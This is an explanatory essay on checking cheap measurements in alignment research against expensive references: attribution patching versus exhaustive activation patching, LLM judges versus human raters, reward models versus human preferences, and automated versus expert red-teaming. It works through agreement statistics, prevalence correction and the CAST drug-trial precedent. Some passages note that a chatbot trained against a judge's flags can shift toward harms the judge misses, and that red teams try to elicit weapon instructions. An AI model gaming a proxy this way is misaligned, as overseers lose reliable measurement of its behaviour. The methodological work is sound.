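# Validating Cheap Proxies Against Expensive References in Alignment Research

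## What are the cheap proxies and the expensive references?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend, and how to find out whether they do. Much of this work depends on measurement, and the measurements researchers most want are often too expensive to repeat. For example, a lawyer can judge whether a chatbot's legal memo is sound, but can't review fifty thousand memos. Researchers commonly find a cheaper measurement, check on a sample that it agrees with the expensive one, and then rely on the cheaper one alone.

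Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes this routine for large language models that grade the output of other AI systems. Researchers collect expert ratings on a convenience sample and compute an agreement statistic. If it exceeds a chosen threshold, they use the model for the remaining ratings and leave the experts' ratings out of the analysis. Kim objects that high agreement does not show that the model and the experts are rating the same thing, and that agreement can vary widely across kinds of items.

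The *proxy* is the cheap measurement that researchers use in place of the *reference*, the expensive measurement they want. The *validation set* is the set of cases for which they have both. The *target setting* is where they will have only the proxy, such as the remaining cases, new models, or future decisions. For example, *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how chatbots respond when a user disagrees with them, using far more responses than people could label by hand. The proxy is a label from a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the reference is a label from an expert annotator. The validation set is a sample of 320 responses spread over the different models, tasks and domains, and the target setting is the full collection.

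A reference is not necessarily correct. In the same work, a second expert labelled 100 of the 320 responses without seeing the first expert's labels. On one of the labels, the two experts agreed with each other hardly more than the language model agreed with the first expert. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.54 between the experts and 0.52 between the model and the first expert. A fifth term, *distribution shift*, covers any difference between the validation set and the target setting. Validating on a random sample from a fixed collection keeps that difference small if the proxy is then used on the same collection, but the difference can be large if the proxy is used on next year's chatbot or on users who are trying to cause trouble.

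### Three uses of a proxy

Whether a proxy is good enough depends on its use. Suppose a language model checks 10,000 chatbot transcripts, of which 100 contain something harmful. It flags 90 of the harmful transcripts and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so it classifies 97.9% of all transcripts correctly.

One use is *screening*, which means using the proxy to choose which cases get the expensive measurement. A person reads 288 transcripts instead of 10,000 and finds 90 of the 100 harmful ones. The false alarms take some time to read. The ten misses are worse, since nobody looks at those transcripts again, but for many purposes this is a very good tradeoff.

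Another use is *estimating* a quantity. If researchers report the share of flagged transcripts as the rate of harm, they will report 2.88% when the true rate is 1%. Collecting more transcripts does not help, because a larger sample reduces noise but not bias. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, offers the rule of thumb that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while machine-made preference data have low noise and high bias.

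Developers can also use the proxy as a *training target*, by training the chatbot to avoid flags. This can reduce flags by making the chatbot harmless or by shifting it towards the kinds of harm that the checking model misses, and the flag count doesn't show which happened. The ten misses are a minor problem when the proxy is only used for screening, but training can increase their number. Generating many answers and keeping the one with the best score has the same risk, to a lesser degree. So even a carefully measured figure of 97.9% is not enough to decide whether the proxy is fit for use.

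### The four pairs

The first pair comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through many layers of computation, producing intermediate results called *activations*. Researchers use *activation patching* to find out which activations matter for a behaviour. They run the model on a prompt that produces the behaviour, replace one activation with the value it takes on a different prompt, and measure how much the output changes. Exhaustive patching repeats this for every component at every position in the prompt, and each repetition requires a separate forward pass, or run of the model from input to output.

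Patching every node individually takes a separate run for each one, and a large model has billions. Chinchilla 70B, a language model from 2022, has about 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024). *Attribution patching* replaces those runs with an estimate for every node at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass (the calculation that yields the gradients). For each node, it multiplies the gradient, which is the slope of the output measure with respect to the activation, by the difference between the activation's two values. On a single pair of prompts, this reduces the number of passes by a factor of close to a billion. Kramár and colleagues propose using the method as a screen, ranking the nodes by estimated effect and then actually patching the top ones to weed out false positives.

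In the second pair, the proxy is an *LLM judge* and the reference is human raters. An LLM judge is a language model that follows instructions to score or label another model's output. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, labelled German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants and paid $0.083 per comment for crowdworkers and about $0.001 for GPT-5.2. Crowdworkers are among the cheapest human raters. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers made 3,069 judgments of legal work, and the estimated value of their time was $48,500, or just under $16 a judgment. The reference therefore costs from about eighty to many thousands of times as much as the proxy, depending on which human raters researchers need.

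In the third pair, the proxy is itself a trained model. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, which gives any new answer a score meant to predict what people would prefer. They then train another model, the *policy*, to produce answers that score well. Estimates of the cost of human choices vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts it at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, while *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives $1 or more as the going rate in 2026, compared with less than one cent for a preference from an AI model. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates one to two cents for a machine-made pair, including the cost of writing the conversations as well as labelling them.

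Time may matter more than money here. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week. At that rate, a training run that needed a million judgments would take at least six years to label, whereas a reward model can score answers as fast as the policy produces them.

This pair also has a second, more expensive reference, which is the quality of the policy a reward model produces. Developers ultimately care about the policy, but they have to train one to measure its quality. The usual check, which is much cheaper, is ranking accuracy, the share of cases in which the reward model scores the answer that people preferred above the alternatives. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) says ranking accuracy is popular because it needs only preference labels and no direct access to the true reward. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the distance between benchmark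 accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy the "proxy gap", and *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that good accuracy is necessary for successful training but does not guarantee it.

A *red team*, in the fourth pair, is a group of people who deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail, for instance by getting the model to give instructions for a weapon. Experts know the subject and change tactics as they go, but developers have to pay for their hours again with each new model. In automated red-teaming, a program or another language model writes the attacks, which takes computing time instead of experts' hours. The usual result is an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts or of test cases in which an attack succeeds. Very often an LLM judge decides what counts as success, so the result depends on two proxies, the automated attacker and the judge. A confirmed break shows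 that a weakness exists, whether a person or a program found it, but failed attacks, however many, show only that this attacker did not get through.

| Proxy and reference | What the proxy measures, and its cost | What the reference measures, and its cost | What a wrong answer leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching for exhaustive activation patching | Estimated effect of every activation; two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts | Actual effect of replacing each activation; one forward pass each, about 2.7 billion for the neurons of Chinchilla 70B on 1,024 tokens (Kramár and colleagues) | Researchers overlook a component that drives the behaviour and explain the behaviour wrongly |
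| LLM judge for human raters | A model's score or label; about $0.001 (Hakimi and colleagues) | A person's score or label; $0.083 per comment from crowdworkers (Hakimi and colleagues), about $16 per judgment from lawyers (*JudgmentBench*) | A study ranks models in the wrong order or misstates how often they cause harm |
| Reward model for human preferences | Predicted preference; one pass through the reward model per answer, once developers have paid for its training data | People's choices between answers; from $0.10 (*Skywork-Reward-V2*) to $1 or more (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*) | Training produces a policy that scores well and serves people badly |
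| Automated for expert red-teaming | Success rate of machine-written attacks; computing time | Weaknesses that skilled people can find; specialists' working hours | A developer releases a model that a skilled attacker can break |

### The medical precedent

Medicine has had this problem for longer, and with worse consequences. A *surrogate endpoint* is an early or easily measured outcome, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that stands in for the outcome that matters to patients. Using one makes trials shorter and smaller. The best-known warning against trusting surrogate endpoints is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST).

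People who have survived a heart attack often have extra, premature heartbeats, which are associated with a higher risk of sudden death. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect that they would also prevent deaths, but nobody knew whether they did. The *Preliminary report* (1989) describes a trial that tested this. The investigators recruited patients with at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms, and first tried up to three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) on each. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients. The investigators randomised only these 1,727 to the active drug or a placebo.

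After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 on the matching placebo (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. The result is especially informative because every patient in the comparison had already passed the surrogate test, meaning that a drug had suppressed their extra beats. The proxy measured this suppression correctly, but the drugs killed people by some other route.

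The likely mechanism is now fairly clear. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) explains that flecainide slows the electrical impulse through the heart. In tissue short of blood, the impulse can then circle back and set off the arrhythmias that doctors feared. The paper adds that doctors overextended the trial's result from patients with a recent heart attack to almost anyone with structural heart disease. People can misapply even a randomised trial with deaths as its endpoint if they extend its result beyond the setting it was designed for.

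The correlation between extra beats and death failed to protect these patients because it came from observing who died. Doctors could use it to identify which patients were in danger, but not to predict what would happen if a drug removed the beats. Damaged heart muscle can cause both the beats and the deaths. In that case, suppressing the beats does not reduce the danger, and any harm from the drug adds to it.

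Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, had published a stricter standard only four months before the CAST report. Prentice calls a variable a surrogate only if a test for *no* effect of treatment on that variable is also a valid test for no effect on the true endpoint. To make this workable, Prentice requires that

*λ*(*t* | *S*, *x*) = *λ*(*t* | *S*),

where *λ* is the rate at which the true endpoint occurs at time *t*, *S* is the history of the surrogate up to then, and *x* is the treatment. In words: once the surrogate's history is known, the treatment carries no further information about the patient's risk. The surrogate must also have some bearing on the risk in the first place, and its effects must not cancel out on average. In CAST, if the main condition had held and fewer extra beats had meant less danger, the treated patients would have died less often than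 the others. They died more often, so the drugs must have affected survival by a path that bypassed the beats.

Under this definition, a variable is a surrogate only for particular treatments. Prentice's example is blood pressure, which may work as a surrogate when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure but is unlikely to when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

Even a surrogate that correlates perfectly with the true endpoint can mislead about a treatment's effect. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows this with two straight lines, one per group, relating the surrogate to the true endpoint. In a made-up example where lower values are better, the true endpoint is exactly 0.1 times the surrogate in the control group and exactly 0.3 times the surrogate in the treated group, so the correlation within each group is perfect. If the treatment lowers the average surrogate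 from 50 to 30, the average true endpoint rises from 5 to 9, yet anyone who looked only at the surrogate would have recommended the treatment. Prentice's condition rules this out because it forces the two lines to coincide.

The condition is hard to use, however, partly because checking it for a new treatment requires measuring the true endpoint under that treatment, which the surrogate was meant to avoid. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a 2024 guideline on reporting trials, rates Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

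*Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) connects the two fields formally by treating AI models' predictions as surrogates for outcomes that are expensive to observe. Prentice's condition carries over fairly well. If researchers use an LLM judge to compare two chatbots, answers with the same judge score should receive the same human ratings on average, whichever chatbot wrote them. The condition fails if one chatbot's style raises judge scores more than human ratings, which can happen even when judge scores closely track human ratings within each chatbot's answers. For a reward model, the "treatment" is training a model on the reward model's scores, a far stronger intervention than swapping one chatbot for another. The analogy is loosest for attribution patching, where researchers can compute the true effect of any single node but must still decide how far to trust the estimates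 for the billions of nodes they don't check.

In each case, the validation set shows that the proxy and reference agreed on that set, under the conditions at the time. What else must be true for researchers to trust the proxy where they have not measured the reference?

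## Which measure of agreement answers the question?

Researchers first have to decide what counts as agreement. They can choose from half a dozen measures, and the same judge can score very well on one and poorly on another.

Suppose an LLM judge labels chatbot outputs as harmful or harmless, with people's labels as the reference. It flags 95% of the harmful outputs and passes 95% of the harmless ones. Researchers validate it on 10,000 outputs, half of them harmful, and it flags 4,750 of the 5,000 harmful outputs and 250 of the 5,000 harmless ones. They then run it on 10,000 outputs from ordinary use, of which only 1% are harmful, and it flags 95 of the 100 harmful outputs and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Some measures of agreement differ between the two sets, even though the judge's error rates on harmful and harmless outputs are the same in both.

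| Measure | Question | Half harmful | 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement (accuracy) | How often do the judge and people give the same label? | 95% | 95% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | What share of the harmful outputs does the judge flag? | 95% | 95% |
| Specificity | What share of the harmless outputs does it pass? | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | What share of its flags are right? | 95% | 16% |
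| Cohen's kappa | How far does agreement exceed what chance would produce? | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pearson correlation | How closely do the labels, coded 0 and 1, follow a straight line? | 0.90 | 0.38 |

Raw agreement is misleading when one label dominates. In ordinary use, where people flag 1% of cases, a judge that never flags anything would catch nothing but still agree with people 99% of the time, and so score higher than a judge with 95% agreement.

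Precision in ordinary use is far below the 95% measured on the validation set because harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. The 5% of harmless outputs that the judge wrongly flags are many more than the 95% of harmful outputs that it correctly flags. Precision also doesn't count the harmful outputs a judge misses, so a judge that flags only one output, and is right about it, has a precision of 100%.

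Sensitivity and specificity each look at only one kind of output, so the base rate (the share of outputs that are harmful) does not affect them. They can still change with the mix of cases, since some harmful outputs are harder to recognise than others. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe three proxies that Meta tested for expert review of scams on a messaging platform. The experts' labels came from a review queue in which suspicious accounts were heavily over-represented. Once the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the whole platform, the proxies' sensitivity was only about 17%, 32% and 30%. (Meta altered the published figures somewhat for confidentiality.)

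### Kappa and rare labels

Cohen's kappa is

*κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement to expect if the two raters assigned labels independently, each at their own usual rate. On the balanced set *P*ₑ is 0.5, so kappa is 0.45/0.5 = 0.90. In ordinary use people call 99% of outputs harmless and the judge calls 94.1% harmless, so *P*ₑ is 0.99 × 0.941 + 0.01 × 0.059, or about 0.932. That leaves very little room above chance, and kappa drops to 0.26. By the convention that *AdversaBench* (2026) gives, values above 0.8 are strong and values from 0.6 to 0.8 are moderate. The same judge would pass easily on one set and fail on the other.

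Researchers disagree about whether to use kappa when labels are skewed. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) used it because most labels were expected to be negative. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) left it out because the labels were skewed, and relied on raw agreement and two alternatives. With two labels, one of these alternatives, prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), equals twice the raw agreement minus one. PABAK is 0.90 on both sets above, but it is 0.98 for the judge that never flags anything, whose kappa is zero. So kappa detects a useless judge, but researchers can't compare its values across sets with different base rates.

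Some papers are too quick to dismiss a low kappa as an artefact. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, reports kappas of −0.01 and −0.02 between a judge and human annotators on two rare kinds of violation, and attributes them largely to the rarity. But on a yes-or-no label, kappa is negative only if the judge flags a smaller share of the real violations than of the other cases. Suppose people find two violations in 100 cases and the judge flags two different cases. Raw agreement is 96% and kappa is −0.02, but the judge has missed both violations. With so few violations this could be bad luck, but then the validation set is too small to show whether the judge can detect them.

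### Screening

In a screen, misses are worse than false alarms, so sensitivity matters most. Precision determines how many outputs people must read to find each harmful one. In the example, they read 590 outputs to find 95 harmful ones, or about six for each, compared with about a hundred for each if they read at random. A judge with a precision of 16% and a kappa of 0.26 can therefore be a very good screen.

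This treats all harmful outputs as equally important, which they usually aren't. If the judge scores severity, researchers commonly report the correlation between its scores and people's. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) notes that early work on LLM judges justified them mainly by this correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's rank correlation does the same for their ranks. Neither requires the scores to be equal, so a judge that rates every output exactly three points higher than people do still correlates perfectly with them.

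Correlation can also be high when the judge fails completely on the worst cases. Imagine 1,000 outputs, ranked by people from least to most harmful. The judge reproduces the order exactly, except that it puts the five most harmful outputs in the middle. Spearman's correlation is still 0.99, because the other 995 outputs are almost exactly in place. If people read the 50 outputs that the judge ranks as most harmful, they will find none of the five. The Pearson correlation is just as insensitive to these errors on a bounded scale, such as 1 to 10. On an unbounded scale it can fail in the opposite way, since a few extreme values that the judge gets right can produce a high correlation even if its other scores are worthless.

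For screening, it is better to report what share of the cases the reference scores as worst are among those the proxy selects. This takes more reference measurements than it might seem, because researchers also have to measure some cases the proxy ranked low to find the ones it missed. Attribution patching has the same difficulty, since its purpose is to find the few components with the largest effects.

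### Estimating a rate

Researchers who know the judge's error rates can correct the bias in a raw count of flags. Let *θ* be the true rate of harm. Flags come from harmful outputs that the judge catches and harmless outputs that it flags by mistake:

observed rate = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms in *θ* gives

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + *θ* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

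and solving for *θ* gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. In the example, the observed rate is 5.9%, so the corrected rate is (0.059 + 0.95 − 1)/0.90 = 1%.

Researchers have to estimate the two error rates, and when harm is rare, a small mistake about specificity makes the corrected rate badly wrong. If they estimate specificity at 96% when it is really 95%, the corrected rate is 2.1%, about twice the true rate. If they estimate it at 94%, the corrected rate falls slightly below zero. This happens because one percentage point of specificity corresponds to 99 of the 9,900 harmless outputs, which is about the number of harmful outputs. Sensitivity matters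 much less. Estimating it at 85%, ten points too low, raises the corrected rate only to 1.1%.

Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

Var = [ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ ] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)².

Here *p* is the observed rate among *n* judged outputs, *q*₀ is the specificity estimated from *m*₀ harmless outputs with human labels, and *q*₁ is the sensitivity estimated from *m*₁ harmful ones. At a true rate of 1%, the uncertainty about specificity has a weight of 0.98 and the uncertainty about sensitivity a weight of 0.0001. With 100 human labels of each kind and 10,000 judged outputs, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points, more than twice the true rate. With 1,000 human-labeled harmless outputs, it is still 0.8 points.

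By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity improves on simply counting the same number of human labels only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%, even if the judge's labels are free and unlimited. At a true rate of 1%, people could label about 1,600 random outputs, count the harmful ones and get a standard error of a quarter of a percentage point. Correcting the judge's estimate to the same precision would take about 9,400 human labels. Other ways of combining the two kinds of label use them more efficiently but still require some from humans. Lee and colleagues also tested seven current judges against votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of anonymous chatbots, and found none accurate enough to improve on human labels alone.

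Published uses of the correction show how fragile it is. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated its judge's specificity from 94 cases, of which the judge got 91 right. With that specificity, the correction turns any observed rate below 3.2% into a negative estimate, which the researchers set to zero. One more mistake among the 94 would have raised that threshold to 4.3%. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and no formula can recover a rate from zero flags. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their permitted limits, reports the uncorrected estimate as its main result and the corrected one as a sensitivity analysis. This seems sensible when the judge's error rates come from a small sample.

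### Single items, averages and rankings

So far the comparison has been between labels on the same outputs, or between rates over a whole collection. Often researchers want something else, namely to know which of two systems is better. Agreement on single items, on an average and on a ranking are separate achievements, and a judge can have any one of them without the others. Suppose people label 1,000 answers from each of two chatbots and find 100 harmful answers from A and 140 from B. Here are three possible judges:

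| What the judge does | Flags for A (people: 100) | Flags for B (people: 140) | Labels that match | Overall rate (people: 12%) | Safer chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses half of each chatbot's harmful answers and flags as many harmless ones | 100 | 140 | 88% | 12% | A (right) |
| Flags 40 harmless answers from A and misses 40 harmful ones from B | 140 | 100 | 96% | 12% | B (wrong) |
| Flags 80% of harmful answers and 30% of harmless ones, for both chatbots | 350 | 370 | 71% | 36% | A (right) |

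The judge that matches people on 96% of answers is the only one that chooses the wrong chatbot. Its kappa is 0.81 and its overall rate is exactly right, but its errors all favour B. The judge that matches people on only 71% of answers reports triple the true rate, yet it ranks the chatbots correctly because it makes the same kinds of error at the same rates for both. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) object in *JuStRank* that testing judges item by item ignores which system produced each answer.

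Real judges show the same pattern. The usual statistic for comparing two rankings is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems that they order the same way minus the share that they order differently. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare answers from nine chatbots in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests, each with one user's vote. Agreement on single contests was poor for every judge, with kappas from 0.05 to 0.30, but tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, with kappas of 0.30 and 0.27, chose the same winner as the voters in 22 of the 23 pairs of chatbots where the votes showed a clear winner. A single user's vote is noisy, but most of the noise cancels over the hundred or so contests for each pair.

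Favouritism does not cancel in this way. The larger judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, ranked the older Claude Opus 4 fourth of nine, while the voters ranked it seventh. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro judged search results with a kappa of 0.46, well above any in Han and Kim's experiment, but its tau across all the search systems was 0.08. It systematically rated systems that used language models to order their results above systems that the researchers had built from human relevance labels. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judge, because the same human labels served as the reference, but it still shows that a higher kappa does not guarantee a better ranking.

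If a judge's error rates are the same for every system, Youden's *J* (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is a good single measure of how useful the judge is for comparing systems. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that such a judge multiplies every true difference between systems by *J*. For the third judge in the table *J* is 0.5, so a true gap of four percentage points becomes two. The paper recommends choosing the judge with the highest *J*, or equivalently the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. In one of its examples, where the base rate is 8.3%, the judge with the higher accuracy (90% against 85%) has the lower *J* (0.49 against 0.61).

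However, *J* does not account for noise. In that example, the judge with the higher *J* also raises many more false alarms, and on these figures the two judges would need nearly the same number of outputs to detect a small difference between systems. At a base rate of 1%, the judge with the lower *J* would need about a tenth fewer.

The assumption of equal error rates is a bigger problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers, where Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large, as the judge, put Qwen ahead by 12.7 points. Its *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting the scores with one shared pair of error rates increased Qwen's lead to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded a tie. With separate error rates for each model, the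 interval no longer excluded a tie, but it was very wide, from −64 to +53 points. Researchers who want a ranking should therefore report sensitivity and specificity for each system, and check the ranking against the reference on at least some pairs.

Tau can also mislead, because it weights all pairs equally. If a judge ranks ten systems correctly except for swapping the top two, tau is 0.96, although the judge has picked the wrong winner. Adding a few obviously bad systems raises tau further. When the decision is between two strong candidates, the relevant measure is how often the judge orders close pairs correctly.

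The same applies to choosing among several answers to one prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement was about which prompts tended to get good answers. Picking the highest-scored answer to each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones, partly because GPT-5 used only about twenty different scores, so answers to the same prompt often tied. In a separate test with two answers at a time, asking GPT-5 directly which was better raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%.

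## Does attribution patching find what exhaustive patching finds?

Attribution patching should be the easiest of the four proxies to check, because researchers can compute the reference exactly for any node they choose and know from calculus what the estimate leaves out. In the evidence so far, the method usually ranks most of the important nodes near the top but often gets the size of their effects badly wrong. In at least one model it failed almost completely.

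### The estimate and what it leaves out

A good language model continues the prompt "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Anna gave a drink to" with "Tom". If the second "Anna" is changed to "Tom", the model continues with "Anna". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI) and use it as a standard test. They test whether a node helps choose the name by running the model on the first prompt with the node's activation from the second, and measuring the change in some output, such as the log-probability of "Tom".

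Let *f*(*a*) be that output as a function of one activation *a*, with the prompt fixed and all later layers recomputed. If the activation is *a* on the first prompt and *a* + *δ* on the second, the *patching effect* is

Δ = *f*(*a* + *δ*) − *f*(*a*).

If *f* is smooth, it has a Taylor expansion:

*f*(*a* + *δ*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*′(*a*)*δ* + ½*f*″(*a*)*δ*² + …

Subtracting *f*(*a*) from both sides and keeping only the first remaining term gives the attribution patching estimate:

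Δ ≈ *f*′(*a*) × *δ*.

Here *f*′(*a*) is the gradient. If an activation consists of many numbers, researchers multiply each number's gradient by its difference and add up the products.

The estimate is exact if *f* is a straight line between the two values, and usually close if the change is small. The first results are consistent with this. Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the method, compared it with exact patching on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. The estimates were good for the outputs of single attention heads, which move information between positions in the prompt. They were bad for the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, where a patch replaces everything the model has computed at that position so far. *RelP* (2025) shows the same weakness in GPT-2 Large and Pythia-410M over 100 IOI prompts. Nanda recommended using the method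 to generate hypotheses, then testing them more rigorously.

### Two ways to miss an important node

Kramár and colleagues identified two common reasons why attribution patching misses important nodes. The first is *saturation*. At each position, an attention head computes a *query* and compares it with the *keys* of that position and earlier ones. The softmax function turns these comparisons into weights between 0 and 1, which determine how much the head reads from each position. When only one key changes, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid, *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends.

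Suppose the input to the sigmoid is 6 on the first prompt and −2 on the second. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88, so the head almost stops reading from that position. But the sigmoid's slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate is 0.0025 × (−8) = −0.02, about 2% of the true change. A researcher who looked only at the top of the ranking would probably miss this node.

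In the opposite direction, from −2 to 6, the slope at the start is 0.105, so the estimate is 0.84, which is nearly right. The same node can therefore look crucial or irrelevant depending on which prompt the researchers start from. Some researchers use gradients from more than one point. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, average the gradients at the two ends, which gives −0.43 for the change from 6 to −2. Averaging the gradients at ten evenly spaced points between the ends gives −0.91.

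Kramár and colleagues propose fixing the estimates for queries and keys by computing the softmax step exactly. They calculate the attention weights that the patched query or key would produce, subtract the original weights, and multiply the difference by the gradient with respect to the weights. In the example, the −0.88 is then exact, and only the layers after the attention weights are linearised. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

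The second reason is *cancellation*. A node can affect the output both directly and indirectly, through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the linear estimate gets the direct effect right but makes the indirect effect 10% too strong, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, and the node looks a tenth as important as it is.

To deal with this, Kramár and colleagues use GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recomputes the estimates for all nodes, and averages their absolute values. Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the indirect effect passes through only one of them. The estimate is 1.00 with that layer blocked, zero with the node's own layer blocked, and still 0.01 with any of the other ten blocked. The formula divides the total, 1.10, by one less than the number of layers, which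 gives 0.10. This is ten times the node's original score, though its exact match with the true effect is a coincidence. GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for each layer of the model, but reusing intermediate results can roughly halve the added computation.

Cancellation between direct and indirect effects may not explain every case that GradDrop fixes. Of the three most underestimated neurons that it recovered in one test, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as the explanation predicts. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

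AtP* is attribution patching with both fixes. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters by counting the forward passes needed to find and confirm the nodes with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching did better than every alternative they tried, including patching nodes in random order, in blocks and in random subsets. AtP* did better still, and it ranked only a small minority of the important nodes too low. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text. Cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair of prompts, so GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many pairs. Kramár and colleagues recommend leaving it out in that case.

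These results are good for screening, but they are weak evidence about effect sizes, because Kramár and colleagues checked only whether the ranking led them to the right nodes. They also tested only small components, such as neurons and parts of attention heads, and suggest exact patching for whole layers. For any particular model, they offer a sampling test that puts an upper bound on the size of a missed effect.

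### A weak correlation and a good circuit

An earlier result had shown that poor estimates can be good enough for some purposes. A *circuit* is a set of components and connections in a model that together perform a task. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used three tasks for which other researchers had worked out circuits largely by hand. The tasks were IOI, completing a phrase like "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year (Greater-Than), and completing the documentation of a piece of Python code. For each task, Syed and colleagues estimated the effect of patching each connection, kept those with the largest estimates, and compared them with the known circuit.

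Syed and colleagues mainly compared attribution patching with ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which works through the model and removes connections whose exact patching effect is small. Attribution patching takes far less computing, yet it recovered the known circuit better than ACDC on two of the three tasks and worse on the third. On the Python task, however, its estimates accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27).

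Attribution patching approximates exact patching poorly, but it can still do better than ACDC, a search that uses exact patching. This is partly because recovering a circuit only requires separating its connections from the rest. On the IOI task, only six connections outside the circuit had an estimate beyond ±0.25. If a connection's true effect is 1, an estimate of 0.5 or 2 is badly wrong but still distinguishes it from the many connections with estimates near zero. ACDC also differs from exhaustive patching because it removes connections one after another, so an early mistake can affect later decisions.

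The other reason is that Syed and colleagues used a different reference. They measured success against circuits that people had found, and by that standard exact patching is itself a proxy. They point out that these circuits are imperfect and that the comparison is impossible for tasks nobody has yet explained. Their success therefore does not show that attribution patching finds what exhaustive patching finds. A better test of that is how many of the nodes with the largest exact effects appear near the top of the ranking, which is the criterion Kramár and colleagues used. Researchers who want to claim that a head accounts for, say, a third of a behaviour also need accurate magnitudes, and an R² of 0.27 is far too low for that.

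Syed and colleagues also report that the best-fitting line between estimates and exact effects had a slope of 0.53, and infer that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. In general this does not follow, because noise alone can flatten the line. The slope of a least-squares line is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. Here the correlation is √0.27, or 0.52, so the ratio is about 1, and the estimates are spread about as widely as the exact effects. The inference does hold for the few connections with unusually large estimates. When the researchers moved the activation gradually from one value to the other for these connections, the effect levelled off along the way, so the effect's slope at the start exaggerated its full size.

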